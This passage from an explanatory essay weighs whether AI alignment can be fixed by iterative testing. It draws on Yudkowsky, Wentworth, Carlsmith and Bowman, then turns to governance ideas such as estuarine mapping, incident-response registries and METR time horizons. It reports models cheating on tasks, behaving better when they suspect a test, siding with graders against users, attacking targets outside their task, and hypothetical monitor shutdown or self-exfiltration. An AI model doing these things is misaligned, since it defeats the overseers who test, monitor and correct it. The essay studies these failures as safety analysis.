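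He also expects many problems to appear only in strong systems. A system benefits from trying to deceive its developers, for instance, only if it understands them well enough to succeed. He accepts that researchers could try to produce such problems early, in weak models, as Anthropic did when it deliberately trained a model to cheat. But they would have to predict and produce every problem that matters, and their solutions would have to keep working in the stronger system. He doubts anyone can do all of this.

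In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty as a gap between "before" and "after" an AI system becomes able to kill its makers. The makers can test their ideas on the system before that point, but the ideas must already work once it has passed. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach once it has left, although a space agency that loses a probe can build another.

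Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, adds reasons for pessimism that don't depend on a sudden leap in ability. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. This fails if they can't see what goes wrong. Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards programmers when fewer error messages reach his dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so customers still have the same problems but the executive no longer hears about them.

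Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, has the same effect. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This corrects some of the faults people notice, but it also favours faults they overlook. This can happen even in a weak model that isn't trying to hide anything.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works perfectly and publishes the plans without asking whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but the damage to people's brains took decades to show, so no laboratory test of the fuel would have revealed it.

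Asking an AI system what to worry about helps only if people can judge the answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder from dung, charcoal and sulphur. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, while another says the ritual will let the lord see distant enemies. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which adviser is right, and testing their claims would mean mixing explosives in his own yard.

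Wentworth concludes that researchers should mostly study cases where iteration fails, because people will probably survive the others. But this assumes somebody will iterate well. The network setting behind the Claude incidents was an ordinary mistake, and it still went unnoticed for months. If developers are that careless about correctable faults, work on correcting them could matter a great deal. Wentworth's examples also show how iteration can fail, but not how often it will.

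### Several claims in one phrase

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to separate the ideas that people combine when they talk about a critical try. He points out that even a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try in one sense, because someone who drank poison couldn't learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is very unlikely. Nobody could learn from an existential disaster either, as Bostrom pointed out, but this doesn't make one likely. Anyone who fears the critical try also needs a reason to think that alignment could well fail.

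People can still learn before a critical try. They might catch an AI system attempting to take over, for example, and study what happened. People sometimes succeed at very hard things the first time. They landed on the moon after working in less dangerous settings that were similar enough to the real one. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about AI comes from a separate claim, that no safe setting will be similar enough. Someone can accept that there will be a critical try and reject that claim.

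He also asks whether a critical try has to happen at all. He ties it to a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. There are four ways they could come to have one:

| Type of advantage | What a takeover would require | Carlsmith's view of preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent acts without help from others | Possible if the rest of the world stays strong enough, and worth working towards |
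| Coordination | Several agents act together | Harder, because people may need some agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power separately within a short period | Harder still, because stopping them from communicating isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | Several agents seek power separately over a long period | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to correct each one |

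People may need one AI system to defend a network against an AI hacker and another to supervise an assistant whose work they can't follow. With these defenses, no single system could take over, but the defenders and the systems they restrain might do so together. Carlsmith suggests preventing agents from communicating unobserved. Even if that worked, a war or a visible attempt by one agent could prompt many others to seek power at once. Many of the agents might also be copies of the same model, with the same faults.

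If people prevent any system from gaining a unilateral advantage, they can keep learning from the failures of individual systems, but they would still have no safe way to test what all the systems might do together. Carlsmith adds that people may not know when a critical try is happening, and that surviving the first may only lead to another with a more powerful system.

### The case for correcting errors on the way

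Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In a 2025 account of its approach to safety, OpenAI said it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, though it had once expected a single leap. If progress comes in steps, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by seeing how people use the current one. They could prepare for a single leap only by being extremely cautious, as OpenAI was in 2019 when it delayed the full release of its GPT-2 model.

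This is the argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps and correcting course after each. The reply to Yudkowsky is that developers would never have to apply lessons from a harmless system directly to an overwhelmingly powerful one, because each system would differ only a little from one they had already watched in use.

Samuel Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, makes a more detailed case for correction in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). He doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt will succeed. But he thinks developers can probably catch the failures. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The developer would work as follows:

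1. Train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless with existing methods.
2. Examine it in many largely independent ways, such as reading its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If there are signs of misalignment, find the approximate cause, return to a copy saved before the problem arose, and train again.
4. Repeat until no signs remain, or change the plan if attempts keep failing in the same way.
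5. Release the model gradually, keep monitoring it, and return to step 3 if new signs appear.

Bowman doesn't trust any single check, but he thinks half a dozen or so good ones together would catch any dangerous model with roughly the abilities of a human expert. To get past them all, the model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and the internal activity that people can read. It would also have to tell real opportunities to misbehave from the many that testers had staged.

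He acknowledges that repeating the loop weakens it, because each round slightly favours models the checks can't catch. To see why the number of rounds matters, suppose the checks together catch 99% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one, and the developer makes independent attempts until one passes.

| Share of attempts that produce an aligned model | Average number of attempts until one passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
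|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |

The same checks are reassuring when alignment usually works but nearly useless when it rarely does. A developer doesn't know which row applies, but 50 consecutive failures would strongly suggest that alignment rarely works. The calculation is too pessimistic if the developer learns from each failure, and too optimistic if the training teaches models to pass the checks, because the 99% then falls over successive attempts.

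Bowman wrote in 2025 that thorough testing could plausibly have caught essentially all the naturally occurring misalignment researchers had seen. The incidents of 2026 are some reason not to rely on that record, since Anthropic admitted that its checks had given no warning of misalignment so severe. But the company later reproduced the behaviour in a simulation, so a better test might have revealed it in advance.

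Bowman doesn't expect his method to work on systems that reason much better than people. He hopes that by then developers will have built aligned AI systems that can do research at about human level and take on much of the safety work. So his proposal covers the trials before Yudkowsky's critical one. A lot then depends on whether people can tell good safety research by AI systems from bad, which is the same problem the medieval lord faced.

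Other writers who take iteration seriously differ in how much they trust it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's argument that it is more than 98% likely. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) starts from a favourable case, in which a fairly powerful AI system mostly accepts correction in situations like those it was trained on, and asks whether careful iteration could make it accept correction everywhere. Its author still thinks that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

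### Gradual progress can still cross a line

Measured AI ability rose fairly steadily for years, which gives OpenAI's argument some support. But whether a system can take over depends on how strong it is compared with whatever would stop it, and steady growth can still cross that threshold at a particular moment. Slower growth gives people more trials close to that moment, but it doesn't make the last step safe.

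If AI is making AI research faster, as METR estimated in November, even smooth progress may leave developers too little time to learn from each intermediate system. OpenAI took almost three months to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. A developer that took that long to find a fault could be testing its next model before it knew what went wrong with the last one.

Behaviour can also change abruptly from one version to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two neighbouring Claude models on a simulated task designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The sentence hardly affected Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%.

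Four days earlier, peralice had written that models often failed to change their behaviour in this way. The new result is tentative, since it comes from one task and a couple of days' work. If it holds up, someone who had studied Fable 5.1 carefully would have been wrong about its immediate successor. A supporter of iterative deployment could reply that an outsider noticed the change soon after the release and that nobody came to harm.

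### An early and a late version of the same model

Yudkowsky and his critics also disagree about whether weak systems fail in the same way as strong ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence, because it compares saved copies of one model from different stages of training.

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what the model does. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The researchers were looking for the second, which is called reward-seeking. Both produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make the model believe that the grader's rewards conflicted with the developers' wishes.

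The researchers used thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, to train opposite beliefs into two copies of the model. One learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers did not put these beliefs in the instructions because a capable model might have recognised the test and acted accordingly. They then gave both copies a task in which the model had made a promise to a supervisor and could finish only by breaking it.

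| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds that the earlier copy would break its promise, and multiplied the late copy's odds by about 68. The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style. Over training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

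The documents had to describe both sides because, in an earlier version of the experiment, a model that learned only what one party wanted tended to assume that the others wanted the same. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leaders would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. When the documents described opposing preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

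These copies came from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at ability and included no safety training, and they weren't the versions the public used. The invented documents also had a side effect. Both sets made the earlier copy much less likely to break promises, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. The percentages therefore depend on the method, though the grader's influence also grew in the programming tests.

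Someone who had tested only the earlier copy would have found a modest influence and badly underestimated how strong it later became. This supports Yudkowsky's point that problems can grow with ability. But the researchers found the trend in a model that wasn't dangerous, and Bowman hopes his checks will do the same. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers do more reinforcement learning, so developers have a warning about at least one fault before it could cause a catastrophe.

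### Models that recognise a test

Developers can learn from failures only if they can see them, and models are increasingly aware that someone may be testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can consider the possibility and then behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% is not a rate of deception. Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. In its audits, an investigator looked for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how clearly these were connected to the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the threshold on this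 score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed those choices, or by how much.

Testers also can't rely on models to say when they recognize a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests less often (72%) and disclosed its awareness more often (11%).

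There is evidence besides peralice's experiment that models behave better when they suspect a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it.

OpenAI, however, found that all six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use (Hsu and Arnesen 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might push past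 a warning that it would have respected in ordinary work.

These results are consistent with each other if models act on what they think the tester wants. A model may then look safer than it is if it guesses correctly, or more dangerous if it guesses wrongly. Højmark and colleagues found that later training made the model more sensitive to such beliefs, so the distortion could grow. They also give selected examples of models gaming the test for reward-seeking itself. In one, the model reasoned that it should side with the users because the graders would reward that.

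Kurtz and Snowden's remark that every diagnostic is also an intervention applies to AI tests in two ways. A test can change how the model behaves while the test is running, and the developer then changes the model by using the result to train it further. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may teach a reward-seeking model only what earns rewards in that setting, without changing what it is trying to do. The next test result will then look better even if the model has not improved.

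In Cynefin's usual examples, this isn't much of a problem. When Omidyar offered his item on eBay, the first customers' response was real behaviour that he could build on, so he didn't need to know what they would have done without the offer. In an alignment test, though, the developer wants to know what the model would do when nobody is testing it. A limited release gets closer to those conditions, since the users' tasks are real. But no responsible developer would give a model a real chance to take over in order to see whether it declined.

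A bad trial result is still informative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside its task in nine of 43 runs. It often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that its justifications for this belief were invalid, and that it frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes everything as a simulation.

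Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better in simulations of this incident. Training may have improved them, or they may have detected that they were being watched. If two organisations with unusually good access can't agree on the reason, nobody else can determine it from a list of passed tests.

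### What a passed test covers

Suppose a company tests an office assistant, model A, in 1,000 independent trials. In each trial, the model comes across a password that would let it switch off the system monitoring it and so finish sooner. It never switches the system off. The company wants to know what it can infer from this about a stronger model, B, that will take over the same work.

By the rule of three, the result puts a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on A's rate of switching off the monitor. But a trial is informative only if A could have switched the monitor off. When the testers ask A outright to do so, it succeeds only half the time, so perhaps 500 of the trials were informative. Suppose A suspected a test in 96% of those, like the Claude model that AISI examined, and always behaves well when it is suspicious. Then only 20 trials show how A behaves when it does not suspect a test.

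| Trials that count | Number | Upper bound on A's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Those in which A could have switched off the monitor | 500 | 0.6% |
| Those in which it also didn't suspect a test | 20 | 14% |

The last row is deliberately pessimistic, because models don't always change their behaviour when they suspect a test. The true bound for A's ordinary work lies between the second and third rows, and cheema's complaint matters because the company can't tell where until it measures how suspicion affects behaviour.

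All of this concerns model A. For the result to cover B as well, more has to be true:

- **B has similar aims.** Højmark and colleagues' late copy came from the same training run as the earlier one, but it responded very differently to what it believed about the grader.
- **B has no important new options.** A stronger model might persuade an administrator to switch off the monitor, or leave it running and falsify what it records. A's trials tested neither.
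- **People can still recognise a failure.** The monitor has to understand what B is doing as well as it understood A.
- **A failure costs no more than before.** A rate of 0.3% means up to 3,000 failures in a million tasks. The company might tolerate that from an assistant that files invoices, but not from one that controls a power grid.

The company can check some of this by testing models between A and B and offering them the new options in a simulation. It should write down what it expects from each model before testing it. If its predictions are right for several models in a row, it has some reason to trust its prediction about the next one. If they keep failing, it has learned from safe tests that A's result doesn't carry over.

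This is the best case for iteration, but developers still have to take a step they can't rehearse, from the strongest model whose failure people could survive to the first whose failure they couldn't. The moon landing's engineers faced a similar step, but they knew the same laws of motion held on the moon. AI developers have no comparable theory of which properties of a model stay the same as it becomes more capable.

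Carlsmith returns to this problem in a later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, where he writes of a "science of non-adversarial generalization". Catching every deceptive model would not be enough, because even a model that isn't faking its good behaviour has to carry it over to situations where it could, for the first time, do something catastrophic.

### Whether anyone would stop

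Both sides think developers need to stop when a trial goes badly. Bowman thinks a warning sign is useful only if the developer goes back and retrains the model. Yudkowsky expects that if one developer stops, another will go ahead.

People have stopped in some recent cases. UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. It was able to resume most of its work by 1 October, about two months after reporting the incident. But AISI has no product to sell, so its pause is weak evidence of what a company would do.

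Anthropic has also paused tests, and it once discarded three days of training to remove an unwanted behavior from a model. Those decisions required fairly small sacrifices. Abandoning a finished model would be much harder if it had failed only one check, the result was ambiguous, and a rival was about to release something similar. Bowman expects many warning signs to be ambiguous, because testers often can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate pattern. He also thinks that how thoroughly a developer should investigate them depends partly on whether others are already taking greater risks.

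This is the weakest part of his proposal. He recommends trial and error partly because competition and the lack of regulation mean that developers can't count on having years to understand alignment properly. But he also says that if alignment is slow and expensive, his method will work only if competitors and regulators give developers as much time as they need. The pressure that leads him to choose the method could therefore stop developers from following it when they need it most. A company can make this less likely by deciding which results would halt a release before it runs a test, when it has no finished model to lose, but that decision won't bind its rivals.

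## Strategy without a fixed end state

A developer that decides in advance which results would halt a release binds only itself, so dealing with rivals requires a strategy that covers many companies and governments. The usual method is to describe the future people want and plan backwards from it. Snowden thinks this fails in a complex system, because nobody can know beforehand which steps lead to that future, and people watching for one outcome overlook better ones.

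### A direction instead of a target

The field guide that Snowden and Rancati wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2021) recommends starting journeys rather than pursuing goals. An organisation collects brief stories about what happens to its staff and the people it serves, and sees which kinds are common. It then asks what it could do tomorrow to get more stories of one kind and fewer of another. If the situation it wants is very different from the present one, it first aims for an improvement closer to the present, then collects new stories and decides again. It measures the direction and speed of change and the effort involved, not the distance to a target.

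Suppose a hospital sets a target of 30% fewer complaints by December. Staff can meet it by making the complaints form hard to find, much as Wentworth's programmers stopped their software from reporting errors. A goal of fewer stories about patients left waiting without an explanation is somewhat harder to cheat, though staff could still choose which patients to ask.

Slides from Cognitive Edge (2026) list what people can manage in a complex system. The list includes the things that influence the system, the interactions between them, and ways of monitoring it, but not outcomes. In Humanity at Scale's *Sense-Making Through Uncertainty*, an interview with Snowden, "Do the Next Right Thing" replaces a long-term vision statement. Cynefin wiki's *Constraint mapping* cautions people to pause and look around before they lurch towards whatever seems to be the next right thing.

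The caution is sensible, because a series of small improvements can reach a point where no further small step helps, even though a much better option exists. It is also hard to show that a strategy has failed if it has no target and no date. Someone also has to decide which stories are better. Snowden and Rancati expect the group doing the work to decide, which may suit a hospital department. This suits AI developers less well, because the people they harm may not be in the group; the Philadelphia police, for example, had no say in how Anthropic tested its models.

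### Estuarine mapping

Snowden's procedure for planning in this way takes its name from an estuary, where the tide flows in and out, sandbanks may move daily, and a granite cliff hardly changes. According to the Cynefin wiki's *Estuarine framework*, a group works through these steps:

1. **Prepare.** The group agrees on a question and collects anecdotes and observations about it.
2. **List the actants.** An actant is anything that influences the situation, whether or not it has intentions. It can be a constraint, an actor such as a person or team, or a "constructor", which reliably changes whatever passes through it, as a training course does.
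3. **Place them on a grid.** One axis is the energy it would take to change each item, such as money, effort or people, and the other is the time. The group judges this from its own position. If people disagree about an item, they break it into smaller parts.
4. **Draw the counterfactual line.** This cuts off the corner where change would take the most energy and time. The group treats everything in that corner as fixed for now. A second, "liminal" line can mark off items that other people could change but the group can't.
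5. **Draw the volatile line.** This cuts off the opposite corner, where change is quick and easy.
6. **Choose actions.** The group decides what to keep, remove or modify among the remaining items, and designs safe-to-fail experiments.
7. **Set a direction.** The group decides which way it wants items to move on the map and how often to redraw it, then combines the small projects into a portfolio.

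Snowden explains in The Cynefin Company's *Cynefin St David's 2023 1 of 2* (2023) that he added constructors partly because people kept hearing "constraint" as "restraint" and forgot that a constraint can also make things possible.

The fifth step is the least intuitive, because Snowden treats a quick, low-effort change as a warning, while in most planning methods it would count as an easy win. His reason is that anything easy to improve is also easy to undo. If an item in that corner matters, the group should first make it harder to change.

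The placements in the following example are invented. A national AI regulator asks how people harmed by an AI agent could learn of the harm within days. In 2026, this took up to several months.

| Item | Energy and time to change | Place on the map | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between developers | Very high, many years | Beyond the counterfactual line | Watch for changes |
| No legal duty to tell victims | High, a year or more | Between the two lines, since parliament could change it | Give evidence to a committee |
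| Developers don't know whom to contact | Low, weeks | Middle | Test several routes |
| Developers' staff fear punishment for reporting | Moderate, months | Middle | Try a confidential channel with two companies |
| Alarm settings at each developer | Very low, minutes | Volatile corner | Require a second person to approve changes |

To work on the third item, the regulator could send a harmless test notice to 30 public agencies. Ten would get it by general email, ten by a call to a duty officer, and ten through a named security contact. The regulator would time how long someone with authority to act takes to reply. If the calls take two hours and the emails two days, it would extend the calls to more agencies. If no route works, it would have wasted some staff time and learned that the problem is inside the agencies.

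The alarm settings show why the volatile corner matters. A developer could make its alarm more sensitive in an afternoon, but a manager tired of false alarms could reverse the change the next day. The regulator might count the change as progress too early, so it is worth securing the setting before improving it.

The regulator's direction would be for victims to hear about more incidents within a week and to learn of fewer from journalists. It would redraw the map every month or so. Developers would probably draw a different map, since they can change their alarms directly while the regulator can only ask or order them to. Comparing the two maps would help both sides.

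The grid's axes measure the effort and time a change takes but not the damage it could do, which is an important omission for AI. Publishing a model's weights takes very little effort or time, and nobody can reverse it. A group applying Snowden's rule about volatile items would catch this if it noticed how much the weights matter, but a group dealing with dangerous technology should mark every irreversible change before designing any experiments.

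### When to regulate, and on what evidence

Governments face these difficulties on a larger scale. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) offers advice on when to introduce rules, how to structure them, and what level of risk should trigger them.

Kolt and colleagues want regulators to be able to act early and at scale. The case for strong action can weaken as evidence improves. For example, closing borders may stop an epidemic while there are few cases, but does much less once the disease is everywhere, even though officials then know far more about it. Scale matters because a regulator that finds a fault in a popular share-trading tool has to deal with everyone who uses it. People may be too slow to check all of this by hand, so Kolt and colleagues think automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks.

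Kolt and colleagues want regulation structured so that rules change in response to new information. The American standards agency NIST calls its AI risk framework a "living document", and the European Union's AI Act has procedures for updating some provisions, although the Act itself is hard to amend. Kolt and colleagues prefer broad standards to detailed rules meant to cover every case in advance. They accept that this leaves regulators to decide what evidence justifies a change. That flexibility is useful for problems nobody has imagined, but it also lets a regulator under pressure keep deciding that the evidence isn't strong enough.

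On thresholds, they advise acting on incomplete evidence when harm could spread quickly. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim red-teaming results, without waiting for the final report. They argue that the harms of delay often multiply, while those of acting early often only add up.

Suppose investigators need eight weeks to find out whether an AI tool has a dangerous fault. The fault would cost each firm using the tool £1,000. The tool is now in 100 firms, and the number doubles every week. Stopping its spread costs £200,000 a week, or £1.6 million over the eight weeks.

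If the fault is real and nobody acts, it will reach 25,600 firms and cost £25.6 million. If the regulator stops the spread at once, the fault will cost £100,000. Acting would therefore save £25.5 million, so it is worth its £1.6 million cost if the chance that the fault is real is above about 6%. But if the tool gains only 100 firms a week, waiting adds £800,000 of damage, which is less than the cost of acting. The regulator should then wait for the report even if it is almost sure the fault is real.

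So the argument supports early action against things that spread by multiplying, not against new technology in general. It also depends on the losses from acting staying additive. If other firms would have built further products on the tool, those losses could compound too.

LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues worry more about overreaction. In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* (April 2024), they warn that policymakers who panic about a new ability may regulate it in a way that locks in something more dangerous. Their study group met to ask whether complexity science could help govern AI. Its members included Robert Axelrod, a political scientist known for his work on how cooperation develops.

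LaForge and colleagues also look for places where a small intervention could have a large effect. One is legal liability. If developers have to pay for the harm their AI causes, more harm leads to more pressure to prevent it, which stabilises the system, so they firmly oppose any blanket shield against lawsuits. They also want hotlines between rival governments and a global observatory, perhaps a network of regional offices, to track incidents and warn when risk becomes unacceptable.

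Another place to intervene is the supply of computing power and training data, which a few companies control. LaForge and colleagues want countries to set up shared centres for researchers and smaller firms. The centres would reduce the power of the largest developers, but if they were powerful enough, they would also allow more organisations to build a dangerous system. Fear of concentrated power is a reason to support the centres and Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try is a reason not to, but complexity science doesn't show which danger is greater.

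*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) points out that people have long experience of intervening in complex systems, including ecosystems, economies and public health. In ecology, however, adaptive management has proved much easier to recommend than to carry out.

### Preventing failure and recovering from it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on resilience. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They also argue that, because experts disagree deeply about the risks, governments should prefer policies that would help no matter who turns out to be right, such as better incident reporting and AI tools that help defenders find security flaws before attackers do.

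Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think such controls are hard to enforce and make society brittle, because everyone depends on a small number of organisations and nobody builds defences in case the controls fail. Jones and colleagues had the same worry about dams and forests. The argument is strong for fraud, phishing and most cyberattacks, where defenders can recover and improve. It is much weaker for a disaster that leaves no defenders. Defenders also may not have time to adapt if AI spreads quickly.

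Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also wants more resilience, but in addition to prevention. He says prevention still has the higher expected value for existential risk. He objects that developers' safety policies cover tests, release decisions and restrictions on use, but include little about how everyone should respond together if those measures fail. Even prevention that works 99% of the time will probably fail eventually if it faces enough threats.

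One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to make itself more capable. This is neither an ordinary security breach nor yet a catastrophe. The developer, cloud companies and government agencies might all have to respond, and none of them has authority over the rest. He expects that they would be having some of the most important conversations for the first time during the crisis.

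He proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would write scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would trigger it to act, what it would do, and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and incompatible plans, and the organisations would practise together. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if its own trigger was met and it failed to act.

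Some experimental evidence supports settling plans in advance. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When players were unsure where the threshold for disaster lay, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Developers who disagree about what counts as dangerous are in a similar position. The registry would make them less uncertain about one another, though it wouldn't remove their uncertainty about the danger.

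Mengesha admits that companies might file impressive plans they can't carry out, or treat the filing itself as preparation. The drills are probably the most valuable part because they soon show whether, for example, anyone on duty at 3 a.m. knows how to disconnect a model within an hour.

Mengesha wants organisations to commit themselves before a crisis, because an uncommitted company can find reasons not to act. Kolt and colleagues instead want regulators to keep their discretion, because the crisis may not match any scenario. A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance how to respond in the first few hours and leave later decisions open.

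### Whether governments can keep up

All these proposals assume that people can observe a change and respond before the next one makes the response useless. METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to the news site Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet*, most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

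If the trend held for those 18 months, the length of tasks that models can handle would double 18 / 3.6 = 5 times, increasing by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours on its new, harder test. Multiplying that by 32 gives 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
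|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 6-fold |

The last column uses roughly the rate METR had measured over earlier years. Growth is exponential, so halving the delay from 18 months to nine would cut the 32-fold increase to less than 6-fold.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had AI models try the same ones. Longer tasks are usually harder for models, so the researchers can fit a curve to each model's success rate and find its horizon, the task length at which the rate falls to 50%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is 4 hours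 and 50 minutes. This is how long the tasks take a person, and it doesn't mean that the model works for that long or can replace someone for that long.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability cannot be measured in equal units, as temperature can. Scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. A model with a horizon 32 times as long is therefore not 32 times as capable, and certainly not 32 times as dangerous. One small improvement might allow it to escape its developer's control, while several doublings in routine programming might hardly affect the risk.

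The trend may also not hold for other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who treat a chart about software tasks as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

The trend could also change. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so growth hadn't slowed by November. That is some reason to take the fast rate seriously, but not to assume it will last another 18 months.

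Measurement is becoming slower and more expensive. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two specialists doing every task, would take 3,200 hours and cost perhaps a million dollars or more. If each task took 864 hours, the total would be 86,400 hours, or about 43 years of one person's work. By the time regulators had good measurements of a model that required such long tasks, developers might have replaced it.

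The 18-month delay could still do harm, but it comes before oversight starts and wouldn't be repeated for every later decision. A law that is slow to pass can still set up an agency that acts within days. Evaluators already working inside a company wouldn't need a new act of Congress each time they saw a new ability. The delay matters most if something irreversible could happen before the evaluators arrive, and a government could shorten it by starting with the simplest powers, such as access to test results.

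A government can slow the growth of AI capabilities instead of speeding up its response. The draft act would allow this too, by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. If horizons doubled every 14 months instead of every 3.6, they would grow 1.3-fold instead of 3.2-fold in the six months a regulator might need to respond.

### How much of the sensing people should do

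Automating some of the work would also save time, but *Where Machines Work Best and Why Humans Remain Indispensable* (March 2026), a newsletter from The Cynefin Company, recommends limits. It gives machines most of the work in the clear domain and lets them assist experts in the complicated domain. In the complex domain, people must lead all the probing, sensing and responding, while machines help find patterns after the experiments. In the chaotic domain, people must act first because they carry the moral responsibility.

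The newsletter is meant to answer the question without debating what machines can do, but much of its case depends on what they can do. It claims that machines don't understand context or consequences, can't create meaning, and know only that something happened. Forecasting is a fair test of part of this claim, because people who forecast elections, wars or markets have to interpret weak and contradictory evidence about systems that Snowden and Boone would call complex.

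In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In December, Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on a separate comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots that used questions from May to August. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, they had led by about 20 points.

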